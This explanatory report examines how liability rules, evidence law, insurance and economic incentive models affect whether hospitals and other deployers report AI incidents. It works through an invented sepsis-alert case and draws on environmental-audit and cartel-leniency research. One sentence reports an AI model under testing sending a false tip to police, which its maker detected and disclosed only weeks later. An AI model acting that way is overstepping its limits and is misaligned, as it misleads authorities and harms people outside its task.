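# Liability Rules and the Reporting of AI Incidents by Deployers and Users

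## How can reporting an AI failure harm whoever reports it?

AI incident reporting is the practice of recording harm or a near miss involving an AI system and passing the record to someone who can act on it: the company that built the system, a regulator, an industry body or a public database. Aviation and nuclear power have collected reports of their failures in this way for decades, and much of the case for doing the same with AI rests on their example. Liability rules determine who must compensate an injured person, and who faces a fine, a criminal charge or the loss of a licence. These rules affect reporting because the people who know most about a failure are often people who may be held liable for it. For example, a hospital or a fleet operator that uses an AI system can learn of a failure well before the system's maker does, and may have helped to cause it.

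Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI, hoping that companies and governments would share their own records too, but they mostly have not. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) puts much of the blame on lawsuits, because a detailed and honest account of what went wrong is the kind of evidence an injured person's lawyer would want. He bases this judgement on long experience rather than measurement, but the legal mechanics behind it are fairly easy to trace.

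### What counts as an incident, and who can see it

The most widely used definition of an AI incident comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to physical or mental health, critical infrastructure, people's legal rights, property, communities or the environment. "Use" includes misuse and use outside the system's intended purpose, so an event can be an AI incident even if the software worked as its designers intended.

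A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Perset and Aranda put near misses in a separate category, "AI hazards". The OECD kept that division in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), which sets out what a report should contain. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents, as does McGregor's database. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, find that the European Union's AI Act ties its definition of "serious incident" to harm that has already happened. The distinction matters for liability because someone can usually sue after a harmful incident, while a near miss has not yet given anyone grounds to do so.

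A provider, usually called a "developer" in American statutes, develops an AI system or puts it on the market. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its own work. A user is an individual who works with the system or relies on it.

In an invented example, a hospital buys software that reads patients' records and scores their risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within hours, from 0 to 100. The software alerts the nurse when a score passes a threshold that the hospital chooses. In March, after complaints about false alarms, the hospital raises the threshold from 60 to 70. In April a nurse tells a manager that the change is worrying. One evening in June a patient scores 74. The same nurse sees that the patient has just had a breathing treatment, assumes that the treatment set off the alert, and overrides it. The score then drops to 65 and stays there all night,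 so the software sends no further alert. By morning the patient is in septic shock. The patient survives, but with permanent kidney failure.

*Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* reports that a children's intensive care unit in Michigan received more than twice as many alerts as staff wanted. Routine respiratory therapy prompted about 15% of them, and the excess created a risk that nurses would close or skip alerts. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes an emergency department where nurses received the alerts and decided whether to involve a doctor; they passed on about 55%. *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software* recounts an outside test of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals had used. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while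 raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalized patients. These problems don't make the tools worthless. Kshatri (2026), in *From AUC to Action*, cites a pooled analysis of 22 studies and 19,580 emergency patients in which alert systems were associated with a 19% lower risk of death. A hospital can reasonably buy such a system and raise its alert threshold, and still be wrong about a particular patient.

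The nurse, the hospital and the provider each know different things about the failure. Only the nurse knows why the 7 p.m. alert looked false. The hospital knows about the change in March, how often staff override alerts and what happened to the patient. The provider knows how the model produces its scores and whether forty other hospitals have had the same trouble, but it may never learn that anyone fell ill unless the hospital tells it. Sidhu and colleagues write that no single organisation can see every sign of harm, and they cite a study of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Wei and Heim offer a comparison from aviation, where air traffic staff filed 7% of the reports of aircraft striking wildlife in the US regulator's database and added information to another 7% that others had filed.

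### From the report to the courtroom

At the end of the shift the nurse files a report with the hospital's safety office:

> I overrode the 7 p.m. alert because I thought the breathing treatment had caused it. I should have called the doctor. We have had fewer alerts since the threshold went up in March, and I told my manager in April that I was worried.

A safety engineer at another hospital could use almost every word of that. So could the patient's lawyer.

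If a nurse reporting an AI failure says "I should have called the doctor," the patient may be able to use that statement in a lawsuit. Courts ordinarily refuse hearsay, meaning a statement made outside court that a party offers as proof that the statement is true. But under the federal rules of evidence, as published by Indiana University, an opponent's own statements are not hearsay. Neither are statements by an opponent's employees about matters within their job, if they made them while they still held it. The textbook section *§ 32.09 Agent Admissions* gives the example of a truck driver who hits a car and says, "I'm sorry. I should not have been drinking." Many older courts kept such a remark out of a case against the employer because the employer had not authorised the driver to speak for it. In 1948, Iowa's supreme court reasoned that a municipal worker "was employed to work for the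 city, not to talk for it." The modern rule no longer requires that authorisation. Responding to alerts is part of a nurse's job, so the patient can offer the nurse's words as evidence against the hospital, and against the nurse too if the patient sues both.

Judges can exclude some statements about what staff are trained to do. In *Ceaser v. Marshalltown Medical and Surgical Center* (2020, available on FindLaw), a teenager fainted after a vaccination and hit her head. Her mother wanted the jury to hear that a physician's assistant had told her staff were trained to make patients lie flat for that injection. The Iowa Court of Appeals agreed that the trial judge could exclude the remark, because nobody had shown where the assistant received the training or that it reflected the profession's minimum standard. The court also noted that a treating doctor's own out-of-court admission can take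 the place of an expert witness. On this reasoning, a nurse's statement that "I overrode the alert" would probably be admitted, while "nurses here always escalate" might not be. Whether "I should have called the doctor" was admitted would depend on whether the judge thought the nurse was qualified to say so.

The nurse's last sentence may do the hospital more damage than the apology does. Negligence depends largely on what the defendant knew, or should have known, before the injury, and that sentence shows that the hospital knew in April. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that an AI company's candid report can show what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short, all of which a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor will want. The dates alone can embarrass a company. Hoefer reports that an AI model Anthropic was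 testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police then criticised the delay, which they could measure because the company had disclosed the episode.

Reports of near misses can also be used against an organisation. Lawyers have long used an earlier accident to prove that an owner had notice of a defect, as the evidence-text section *Rationale* explains. Suppose that in May a doctor had caught a similar case in time and written it up. The May patient has no injury and so no claim, but the June patient can use the write-up to show that the hospital knew. An organisation that collects near misses and does nothing about them is arguably in a worse position in court than one that never collected them, while one that acts on them gains some evidence of care. The published test of the Epic model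 could also put a hospital on notice without any report of its own.

The patient's lawyer would get the nurse's report mainly through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. American discovery is broad. A federal litigant can ask for anything that is relevant to the claims and proportionate to what is at stake, unless a privilege protects it, even if the document would not be admissible at trial. The lawyers could request the report, the minutes of the March meeting and the manager's emails, and could question the nurse under oath. European courts have traditionally ordered much less discovery, though newer EU rules on disclosure of evidence allow more.

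Silence therefore protects the hospital less than it might appear to, because the software has logged the 74, the override, the 65 and the change of threshold whether or not anyone writes a report. A report adds the nurse's reasoning, the regret, and the link between a setting changed in March and a patient harmed in June. This explanation also makes the report useful to others. McGregor observes that many companies compromise by collecting user complaints, bug reports and notes of model flaws, which serve some of the purposes of incident records, while avoiding the words "harm" and "incident".

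The same file can also increase what the hospital owes if it loses, by supporting a claim for punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than to compensate for a loss. American courts generally reserve them for conduct worse than carelessness, such as conscious disregard of a known danger, though the exact test varies by state. A missed alert alone is unlikely to qualify, but it might if the file shows that a nurse warned of the problem in April and a manager then wrote that lowering the threshold again would take too much staff time. Some states also forbid insurance against punitive damages, so a hospital there would have to pay them from its own funds.

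### Regulators, employers and insurers

Regulators, like private plaintiffs, can use a report against the person or company that made it. In a Virginia case described in the Chicago Daily Law Bulletin article *Cases split on investigative report* (2022), Utility Trailer Manufacturing asked its safety director to write a report on a forklift accident. The state's commissioner of labor and industry then tried to use the report to prove that the company had broken a workplace safety regulation. Wei and Heim argue that if a voluntary reporting system sends reports to an agency that can fine the people reporting, fear of a fine may deter them.

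The risks to the nurse are more personal. An employer can discipline or dismiss the nurse, a nursing board can suspend or revoke the nurse's licence, and in rare cases a prosecutor can bring charges. The case that American nurses know best involved an override, though not of an AI system. In 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, overrode an electronic medicine cabinet, took out a paralysing drug instead of a sedative, and gave it to a patient, who died. Vaught promptly admitted the error. The hospital dismissed her, the state board later revoked her licence, and in 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The judge imposed probation. Her candour did not start the prosecution, which followed an anonymous complaint that brought in federal inspectors in 2018. But it left her with little to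 dispute, and a nurse deciding whether to write "I overrode the alert" is unlikely to give much thought to how the prosecution began.

The nurse's interests differ from the hospital's here. The hospital may want a full account from the nurse to fix the problem, or to show that one person's mistake, rather than its policy, caused the harm. A nurse who suspects the second motive has good reason to write less.

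Insurance adds a contractual obstacle. Liability insurers pay for the defence and any settlement and want control over both, so their policies commonly forbid the policyholder to admit liability, make an offer or promise a payment without the insurer's consent. British policies tend to mention admissions expressly. The standard American general liability form has much the same effect by making the policyholder bear any payment or obligation it takes on voluntarily. If the hospital breaches such a clause, the insurer may refuse to pay, although courts in many states first require the insurer to show that the breach harmed its position.

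Read strictly, a no-admission clause does not stop anyone from reporting facts. "The alert fired at 7 p.m. and the nurse overrode it" admits no liability. "Our threshold was too high and this patient suffered for it" comes much closer, and a cautious risk manager will delete it rather than argue with the insurer, even though it is the sentence other hospitals most need. Insurance also encourages disclosure to the insurer. Many professional liability policies cover only claims made during the policy year, but let the policyholder secure cover for a later claim by notifying the insurer early of circumstances that might lead to one. So the hospital has a strong reason to tell its insurer about the patient quickly and in detail, and a reason to tell everyone else as little as it can.

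### What ordinary evidence law already shields

Some American rules of evidence exist because the threat of a lawsuit might discourage useful behaviour. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence covers repairs and other measures taken after an injury that would have made the injury less likely. Nobody may use such a measure to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defect in a product or the need for a warning. A court may still admit it for other purposes, such as to contradict a witness or, if the parties dispute the point, to show who controlled the equipment or whether a precaution was feasible.

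*Limiting Limited Liability* (McQuillan, 2023) sets out the drafters' two reasons for the rule. The first was that a repair is weak evidence of earlier fault. They borrowed this point from Baron Bramwell, a Victorian judge who would not infer past foolishness from the fact that the world "gets wiser as it gets older." The weightier reason, one of policy, was that people will hesitate to make things safer if doing so helps their opponents in court.

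If the hospital lowers the threshold in July, the rule prevents the patient from presenting the change to the jury as an admission of fault. *§ 13.03 "Remedial Measures" Defined* lists new safety devices, changes in company rules and changed warnings among the covered measures. It also lists disciplining or dismissing the employee who caused the injury, so if the hospital fired the nurse, the patient could not use the firing to prove the hospital's fault.

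Rule 407 does very little to keep the report itself out of evidence. Federal courts mostly hold that post-accident reports fall outside the rule, because an investigation prevents nothing until somebody acts on it. The closest model for the hospital's position may be a 2017 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana in *Ponds et al v. Force Corporation*. Two days after an accident on a rail car, a contractor named SGS produced a "Root Cause Investigation Report" with a summary, a view of the cause and seven corrective actions, such as retraining staff to face the direction of travel. The judge ordered the parties to black out the seven actions but found that Rule 407 did not bar the rest of the report, including the cause. If a court treated the nurse's report the same way, a recommendation to lower the threshold would be blacked out, but the override, the regret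 and the April warning would remain.

The March decision to raise the threshold is also unprotected, because it came before the injury. Even later fixes may not be protected. McQuillan describes a split over whether the fix must respond to the injury in question. In *Chlopek*, a federal appeals court excluded evidence of a new warning label on a cooling device and held the maker's motive irrelevant. In *Davol*, a case about hernia mesh, a federal judge in Ohio required a causal link between the injury and the measure. If the hospital lowers its threshold in July only because the provider has shipped a new version, *Chlopek*'s approach protects the change, but *Davol*'s may not. States also differ. Rhode Island admits evidence of later repairs. Massachusetts courts have gone beyond the federal rule by excluding the results of a defendant's own investigation into the causes of an accident,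 according to the Massachusetts Guide to Evidence's *Section 407. Subsequent remedial measures* (2026). They still admit later repairs to prove that the defendant knew of the danger.

Rule 408 protects settlement talks by barring both sides from using an offer to settle a disputed claim, or a statement made while negotiating over it, to prove or disprove the claim. The rule requires a dispute, but courts do not insist on a filed lawsuit; one federal appeals court, quoted in a decision on FindLaw, thought "an actual dispute or a difference of opinion" was enough. When the nurse files the report at the end of the shift, however, the family does not yet know that anything went wrong, so there is nothing to dispute. *§ 7.11 Compromise Statements* says the rule does not apply if a person volunteers an admission of liability immediately after an incident.

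The hospital also cannot protect the report from discovery by producing it during negotiations. The Senate committee note to the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 408. Compromise and Offers to Compromise* explains that a party should not be able to immunise an otherwise discoverable document in that way. Under the current wording, in Indiana University's *Rule 408. Compromise Offers and Negotiations*, what a regulated business says while negotiating with a public agency over that agency's regulatory claim may also be used as evidence in a criminal case. Rule 409 excludes an offer to pay a patient's medical bills from evidence, but not an accompanying remark such as "this was our fault".

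### Bringing in the lawyers

The remaining protections are those for legal work. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. Since the Supreme Court's 1981 *Upjohn* decision, the privilege in federal courts has also covered what ordinary employees tell their company's lawyers when the company is seeking legal advice. If the hospital's counsel interviews the nurse in order to advise on the patient's likely claim, the patient normally cannot get the notes. The privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so the patient's lawyer can still ask whether the nurse overrode the alert, but not what the nurse told counsel.

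Work product is a separate protection for material that a party or its representative prepares because it expects litigation. A judge may still order the release of factual material if an opponent badly needs it and cannot get its equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship, but the lawyer's theories about the case are almost entirely protected.

An ordinary incident report fits neither category comfortably. Nurses file such reports because hospital policy asks them to, after every fall and every wrong dose, and mostly nobody is thinking of a lawsuit. A hospital can try to change this by having lawyers commission the inquiry, as companies often do after a data breach, but a court will look at the real purpose. The larger difficulty is that both protections reward keeping the document close. Sending the lawyer's analysis to the provider, a regulator or a public database will usually waive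 attorney-client privilege, and it may well waive work product if an opponent is likely to see it. McGregor advises companies to have in-house counsel turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. That may well make one company's product safer, but it sends nothing to the hospital across town. (Hospitals do have some special statutory privileges for safety reviews, which a law firm or warehouse using AI generally lacks.)

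### What a stronger protection would change

Proposals to encourage reporting often promise "protection" or a "safe harbour", a rule that frees a party from some liability or penalty if it meets stated conditions. These terms cover very different arrangements. For the hospital, which faces both the patient and a health regulator, the main options would work roughly as follows.

| Protection | Can the patient's lawyers obtain the report? | What can opponents do with it? | Can the patient still win? |
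|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege | No, unless the hospital waives it | Nothing | Yes, from logs, records and testimony |
| Inadmissibility | Often yes | Follow its leads, but not put it in evidence | Yes, from other evidence |
| Use protection | Depends on the statute | Not use it against its author in the proceedings covered | Yes, from facts proved independently |
| Penalty waiver | Yes | Use it in a lawsuit; the regulator cuts or drops its own penalty | Yes, with the report in hand |
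| Full immunity | Perhaps, but little turns on it | Nothing, within the immunity's scope | No |

Making a report inadmissible protects the person who files it less than it might seem, because litigants may still be able to read it. Alan Armstrong Law, an aviation practice, quotes a federal appeals court as saying that no one may use reports by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal body that investigates crashes, as evidence in a damages suit over the accident. Litigants can still read those reports. If the nurse's report had the same status, the patient's lawyer would learn from it about the April warning and would soon question the manager under oath.

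Drafters of use protection can easily forget to specify who counts as the report's author. If the statute protects the person who wrote the report, the nurse benefits but the hospital may not. If it protects the organisation that submitted the report, the hospital could submit a document describing the nurse's override and then use it to dismiss the nurse. Drafters must also decide whether the protection covers evidence that opponents find by following leads in the report. US criminal law extends protection to such evidence when the government compels testimony under a grant of immunity, and prosecutors must then show that their evidence came from an independent source. Without that heavy burden, a well-resourced opponent can often use the leads to reconstruct the report.

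A penalty waiver can be valuable where fines are the main worry. In this case it would not reduce the hospital's largest potential liability, the patient's claim for a lifetime of kidney treatment. Full immunity would remove that liability, but the patient would bear the cost instead.

American policymakers have raised these options for AI but have not chosen any. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency, asked what safe harbours or liability waivers should cover organisations that disclose incidents. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) reports that only a small minority of commenters discussed safe harbours, and some of them doubted that companies should have one for harm from their own AI systems.

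### When two parties share the fault

The patient could sue the AI provider as well as the hospital, and it is not clear how a court would divide the blame. NTIA listed the split between AI developers and the organisations that use their systems among the open questions, and the companies that wrote to it took predictable positions. Salesforce, which sells general-purpose business tools, held that the customer is responsible for deciding how to use them. Anthropic warned against making developers solely responsible for every harm. In medicine, the prevailing view gives clinicians much of the responsibility. *Artificial intelligence in ventricular arrhythmias and sudden cardiac death* describes AI tools as assistants whose output doctors should supervise and, when necessary, override. In the hospital's case, however, the nurse's mistake was overriding the tool.

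Sharing the fault for a failure can deter a hospital from reporting it. If the hospital reports that the alert missed a patient, the provider has every reason to respond that its software did flag the patient at 7 p.m., that a nurse overrode the flag, and that the software would have flagged the patient again at the original threshold of 60. In *Ponds*, Force Corporation, the company that the injured worker was suing, wanted the jury to see SGS's root-cause report, including two of the corrective actions, in order to pin fault on SGS. The judge excluded those two items because SGS had by then joined the lawsuit. Courts agree that Rule 407 does not apply to repairs by someone outside the case, so if the patient sued only the provider, the provider could probably tell the jury about the hospital's new threshold.

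Under other conditions, shared fault can encourage selective reporting. Suppose the patient's damages come to $2 million in a state where each defendant pays only its own share. The hospital saves $200,000 for every ten percentage points of blame it shifts to the provider. It might then report early and loudly that "the AI failed to detect sepsis overnight", which is true, but leave out what happened in March. The provider could file an equally true report about user error. A count of the causes of AI incidents based on such reports would partly reflect how AI fails, but perhaps depend more on which party reached the regulator first.

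The nurse is in the weakest position. The hospital can blame the model and the provider can blame the threshold, but both could accept the nurse's override as the explanation, and the nurse has already put it in writing.

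## When does an operator gain by reporting?

An operator, meaning a deployer that runs an AI system day to day, may know of a failure that nobody outside the organisation has noticed, and must choose whether to report it. Economists have modelled this choice since the early 1990s, mostly for polluters, price-fixers and dishonest brokers. Their models leave out conscience and professional duty, which motivate many people, but they show how strong the incentive must be before an organisation that cares only about money will report a failure.

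### The price of silence

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models people who can profit from an act that harms others. An authority examines each person with probability p and fines each offender it catches an amount s, so an offender's expected fine is ps. The authority also lets offenders report the act themselves, pay a smaller fine, r, and avoid examination. Offenders will report if r is no more than ps, so the authority should set r at ps or slightly less.

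If the fine is $1 million and the chance of detection is one in ten, an offender that reports itself should pay about $100,000. Offenders then expect to lose the same amount whether or not they report, so the offer doesn't make breaking the rule more attractive. It does save the authority money, because the authority no longer has to examine firms that have confessed. For example, if the authority examines a tenth of all firms at $5,000 each, and 30 of 100 firms break the rule and confess, it examines seven firms instead of ten and saves $15,000. Offenders would stay silent if the discount were smaller, and a larger discount would lower the expected penalty for anyone planning to break the rule and confess.

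The discount should therefore shrink as the authority becomes more likely to find out anyway, from most of the penalty when investigators have nothing to very little when they are closing in. The argument also applies to accidents, where people report harm that their carelessness only made more likely. Risk-averse people benefit further because they exchange an uncertain penalty for a known one. But Kaplow and Shavell point out that an authority has to process every report, which may not be worthwhile for trivial offences. *Creating incentives for industry self-policing* (2000), an evaluation of American environmental policy, adds that self-policing reduces inspection costs without eliminating them, because the threat of inspection has to stay credible.

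Another benefit of reporting is early repair. In the model from *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Innes, 1999), firms that stay silent clean up only when an authority catches them, whereas firms that report can clean up immediately. *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement* (Innes, 2001) adds that firms that report don't waste money on avoiding detection. The repair argument applies to some AI incidents more than others. A hospital can change an alert threshold without telling anyone, but it can't repair a flaw in the provider's model, and other hospitals will keep using that model until somebody tells the provider.

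### Adding the lawsuit

Kaplow and Shavell's authority controls both the penalty for silence and the price of confession. An AI operator may also owe damages to an injured person, and a regulator usually can't discount those. To include them, let D be the damages, p the chance that the operator ends up paying them if it stays silent, and q the chance that it pays them after a report. Let r be any penalty on a reporter, and F the extra penalty for concealment if the failure comes to light. The operator gains by reporting when

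> qD + r < p(D + F)

The left side is the expected cost of reporting, and the right side is the expected cost of silence. Without damages, the rule reduces to r < pF, which is essentially Kaplow and Shavell's. Once damages are included, the operator's choice also depends heavily on the gap between q and p. Because a report can alert the injured person and serve as evidence, q will usually be higher than p.

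Suppose that damages would be $1 million, that the operator's chance of paying them is 10% if it stays silent and q = 40% if it reports, and that reporting avoids the penalty F. Reporting then costs $400,000 on average. Silence costs $100,000 plus a tenth of F, so the operator gains by reporting only if F exceeds $3 million. If a legal protection cuts q to 15%, reporting costs $150,000 on average and F need only exceed $500,000.

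| Chance of paying after silence (p) | Chance of paying after a report (q) | Concealment penalty (F) needed, if D = $1 million and r = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | More than $39 million |
| 10% | 40% | More than $3 million |
| 10% | 15% | More than $500,000 |
| 10% | 10% | Any amount above zero |
| 90% | 95% | More than about $56,000 |
| 90% | 100% | More than about $111,000 |

When p is near 1, the operator has little to lose by reporting. If the injured person already has a lawyer and the software's logs record most of what happened, a concealment penalty of only about $111,000 would make reporting worthwhile, even if the report guaranteed that the operator would lose. If the operator has a 1% chance of paying when it stays silent, the penalty would have to be 39 times the damages, which few legislatures would consider for a failure to report. These hidden failures are also the ones that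 other operators are least likely to learn about without a report.

An operator that reports an incident is certain to pay any fine on reporters, but one that conceals it pays the concealment penalty F only if someone finds out. At p = 10%, fining a reporter $50,000 therefore raises the F needed to make reporting worthwhile by $500,000. A penalty waiver, such as those used in aviation, removes that $500,000 but not the $3 million of F needed because of the lawsuit.

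A protection that lowers q can benefit the injured person if it induces a report from an operator that would otherwise have stayed silent. In the example, the operator would stay silent without the protection unless F exceeded $3 million. The injured person's expected compensation is $100,000 if the operator stays silent and $150,000 if the protection induces a report. But the protection also covers an operator that would have reported anyway, and in that case it lowers the injured person's expected compensation from $400,000 to $150,000.

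If a liability insurer pays the damages and the operator has to pay any fine itself, the operator's condition for reporting moves back towards r < pF, which makes reporting more attractive. But the insurer still cares about q, and can raise the premium or object to the report.

### The incentive not to look

The inequality assumes that the operator already knows about the failure, but an operator may lose money by finding out. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) describes how the Coors Brewing Company conducted a costly review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol vapour. Colorado's health and environment department sought more than $1 million in fines based on the company's disclosure, without which the department would never have known of the emissions.

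In the model, a firm decides whether to look for a problem and whether to fix what it finds. Looking makes the regulator more likely to detect the problem, because it produces documents and gives employees something to leak. Suppose a harm of $900,000 would cost $600,000 to fix, and the regulator detects it 30% of the time if the firm has looked and 15% if it hasn't. With a fine of $3 million, a firm that has looked faces an expected fine of $900,000, so it will fix the problem. A firm that hasn't looked faces an expected fine of only $450,000, which is less than the cost of the fix. It therefore prefers not to look, even though finding and fixing the problem would make society $300,000 better off, minus the cost of the search. Firms have even less reason to look if they might find problems that aren't worth fixing, because finding those only raises the chance of a fine.

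Pfaff and Sanchirico would ideally fine firms less if they have investigated, whether or not they report or fix what they find. Since a regulator can rarely see how thoroughly a firm has investigated, they suggest using how the regulator discovered the violation as evidence. In their example, the regulator finds a revealing document in 70% of the cases it detects at firms that investigated, but in only 20% at firms that didn't. A fine of one and a third times the harm with such a document, and eight times the harm without one, makes the expected fine equal to the harm for both kinds of firm. (The article prints the first figure as one-third, but the calculation works only with one and one-third.) A regulator would need decent estimates of those percentages, which would be hard to get for AI failures. The principle is still useful, and an operator's own file on a failure should count in its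 favour when a regulator sets the fine.

Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, show that raising fines can't always solve this problem. They imagine a firm that is liable for its employees' wrongdoing however careful it has been. Without monitoring, five employees break the rules and the government has a one-in-five chance of detecting each violation, so the firm expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three employees break the rules, but the chance of detection rises to one in two. The firm now expects to pay one and a half fines, plus the cost of monitoring. Doubling the fine doubles the difference in expected fines. Monitoring would reduce the firm's expected fines only if it cut the number of violations below two.

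Their main subject is deliberate misconduct, and most AI failures are not deliberate. Monitoring an AI system may also prevent more harm than monitoring dishonest brokers, because an operator that finds a bad setting can change it for every later case. Even so, a hospital that reviews every overridden alert faces the same two effects: fewer injuries, and more evidence about those that still happen. Whether the hospital gains depends on whether preventing injuries reduces its liability more than the added evidence increases it.

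Arlen and Kraakman would make part of the penalty depend on whether the firm monitored, investigated and reported properly. For example, a firm will monitor if it owes nothing when it monitors adequately and can expect to pay twice the cost of monitoring when it doesn't. They prefer to keep substantial liability even for firms that meet all their duties, so that those firms still bear the cost of the harm they cause. Firms that fail in their duties would face a heavier penalty. Courts would have to decide what counts as adequate monitoring, and they may do this badly for a new technology. But Arlen and Kraakman argue that even a poorly specified duty will produce some monitoring, while strict liability may produce none.

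### Whose calculation is it?

Real operators won't know p or q precisely. Kaplow and Shavell list underestimating the chance or size of punishment among the reasons why people fail to report. In the case where q is 15%, if an operator thinks its chance of paying after silence is 2% when it is really 10%, the concealment penalty must exceed $6.5 million, instead of $500,000, to make it report. They also list ignorance, as when a firm doesn't realise that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxin. The same can easily happen with software that fails without any visible error, and a concealment penalty can't make an operator report a failure it hasn't noticed.

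Concern for reputation can encourage or discourage reporting. Bad publicity after a report works like an increase in r, and the scandal of a cover-up works like an increase in F. A hospital that competes for patients may fear the publicity more because it is certain, whereas a company that depends on regulators' trust may fear the scandal more. Official penalties may have little effect on large firms. Coffee (2022) argues that corporate fines, even record ones, seldom affect a company's share price, and that companies rarely report their own misconduct despite legal incentives to do so. The inequality predicts this lack of reporting when F is small and p is low, but it could also occur because managers simply don't make the calculation.

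Individuals decide whether an operator reports, and their interests may differ from the operator's. Arlen and Kraakman note that managers of publicly held companies bear much of the burden of preventing and detecting wrongdoing but don't directly bear the company's liability for it. Suppose a hospital would save money by reporting an incident, but the report would reveal that a manager ignored a nurse's warning. The manager may lose their job over the report, and may also be the person who decides whether to send it. The nurse would get no share of the savings.

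Angelucci and Han model employees and employers separately. In their model, the authority should promise employees who confess a lower sanction than they could expect if they kept quiet. Employees who are indifferent to risk should get full amnesty, and employers who report should get a partial reduction. The model concerns misconduct that employees choose to commit, so it doesn't show exactly how to treat an honest mistake at a bedside. It does show why reducing only the organisation's sanction may not persuade the people who hold the information to report it.

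### Environmental audits: lower fines and secret files

American environmental law offers a rough test, because the federal government mainly reduced the penalties for firms that report, while many states also protected those firms' documents. In December 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted an audit policy to encourage firms to find, disclose, correct and prevent violations voluntarily. EPA waives the "gravity" part of the fine, which reflects the seriousness of the violation, if a firm finds the violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly, corrects it within 60 days and meets the other conditions. If the firm finds the violation some other way, EPA reduces that part by 75%. EPA still collects whatever the firm saved by breaking the rules, and gives no discount for violations that may cause serious harm. The policy therefore lowers r but does not change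 q.

By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities to EPA, which cited these numbers as proof of success. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) examined the case files from 1994 to 1999 and found that 91.5% of the violations concerned reporting or record-keeping, compared with 17.0% in EPA's ordinary enforcement. The average proposed fine in these cases, before any discount for disclosure, was $5,674, compared with $17,800 in ordinary administrative cases and $527,236 in civil cases. Of 600 violations that an EPA newsletter described in 1998, 511 seem to have been one telephone company's failure to tell local authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

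One of Pfaff and colleagues' explanations resembles the reporting inequality. Since EPA waives only the gravity part of a fine, a firm gains by disclosing if that part's share of the fine is larger than the chance of escaping detection. With a 10% chance of detection, gravity must make up more than 90% of the fine. That is plausible for a missing form, which saves a firm almost nothing, but much less plausible for a filter the firm should have replaced years ago. Pfaff and colleagues couldn't test this because EPA's data don't divide the fines into their parts. Because a missing form rarely injures anyone, the policy's exclusion of serious harm would produce a similar pattern, and so would fear of lawsuits. *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* notes that EPA's only formal evaluation was a voluntary survey, in 1999, of a small number of companies that had disclosed violations. That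 survey can't show why other companies didn't disclose theirs.

*Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) uses data on toxic emissions from 93 industries across the fifty states between 1989 and 2003 to compare two kinds of state law. An audit privilege keeps a firm's audit report out of legal proceedings, while complete immunity spares the firm any penalty for the violations it reports. In the main models, privilege was associated with emissions 8% to 16% lower than the sample average would suggest, and complete immunity with emissions 4% to 12% higher. Guerrero and Innes interpret this to mean that privilege encourages firms to look for problems, but that immunity removes too much of the reason to avoid causing them. The journal version, *Self-Policing Statutes* (Guerrero and Innes, 2013), also reports that privilege tends to reduce pollution.

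This is the best evidence here for lowering q rather than abolishing liability, but it should be discounted somewhat. Twenty of the 22 states with immunity laws also had privilege, and only four had privilege alone, so separating the effects of the two depends on a few states and on differences in timing. The emissions figures come from the companies' own reports to EPA. The study measured pollution, the outcome that ultimately matters, but it can't show how many additional problems firms found or disclosed.

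### Cartels: when a confession invites a lawsuit

Competition authorities depend heavily on confessions, because firms that secretly fix prices try to leave no evidence. Leniency programmes offer a cartel member a reduced fine, or none at all, if it reports the cartel and cooperates. The customers who overpaid can still sue. A VoxEU column explains that a leniency application may make their claims more likely to succeed, partly because they may be able to use the evidence the applicant gave the authority. A company that escapes the fine could therefore still be worse off for having confessed.

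The European Union's 2014 directive on damages tried to limit this risk. According to FREE Policy Briefs' *On Leniency, Damages and Deterrence* (2015), it stops claimants from using leniency statements in court and generally limits the immune company's liability to its own direct and indirect purchasers. Cartel members can ordinarily owe damages to one another's customers as well, so the directive reduces both q and D for the company that confesses.

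The same brief describes an alternative from the economists Buccirossi, Marvão and Spagnolo, which Hungary has used since 2011. They would minimise the immune company's civil liability but give claimants full access to the evidence, including the leniency statement. Suppose this cuts the company's damages from $1 million to $100,000 but raises the chance of paying them to 90%. Reporting then costs $90,000 on average, while silence still costs at least $100,000 at p = 10%. The company gains by reporting even without a penalty for concealment, and its customers get better evidence against the other cartel members.

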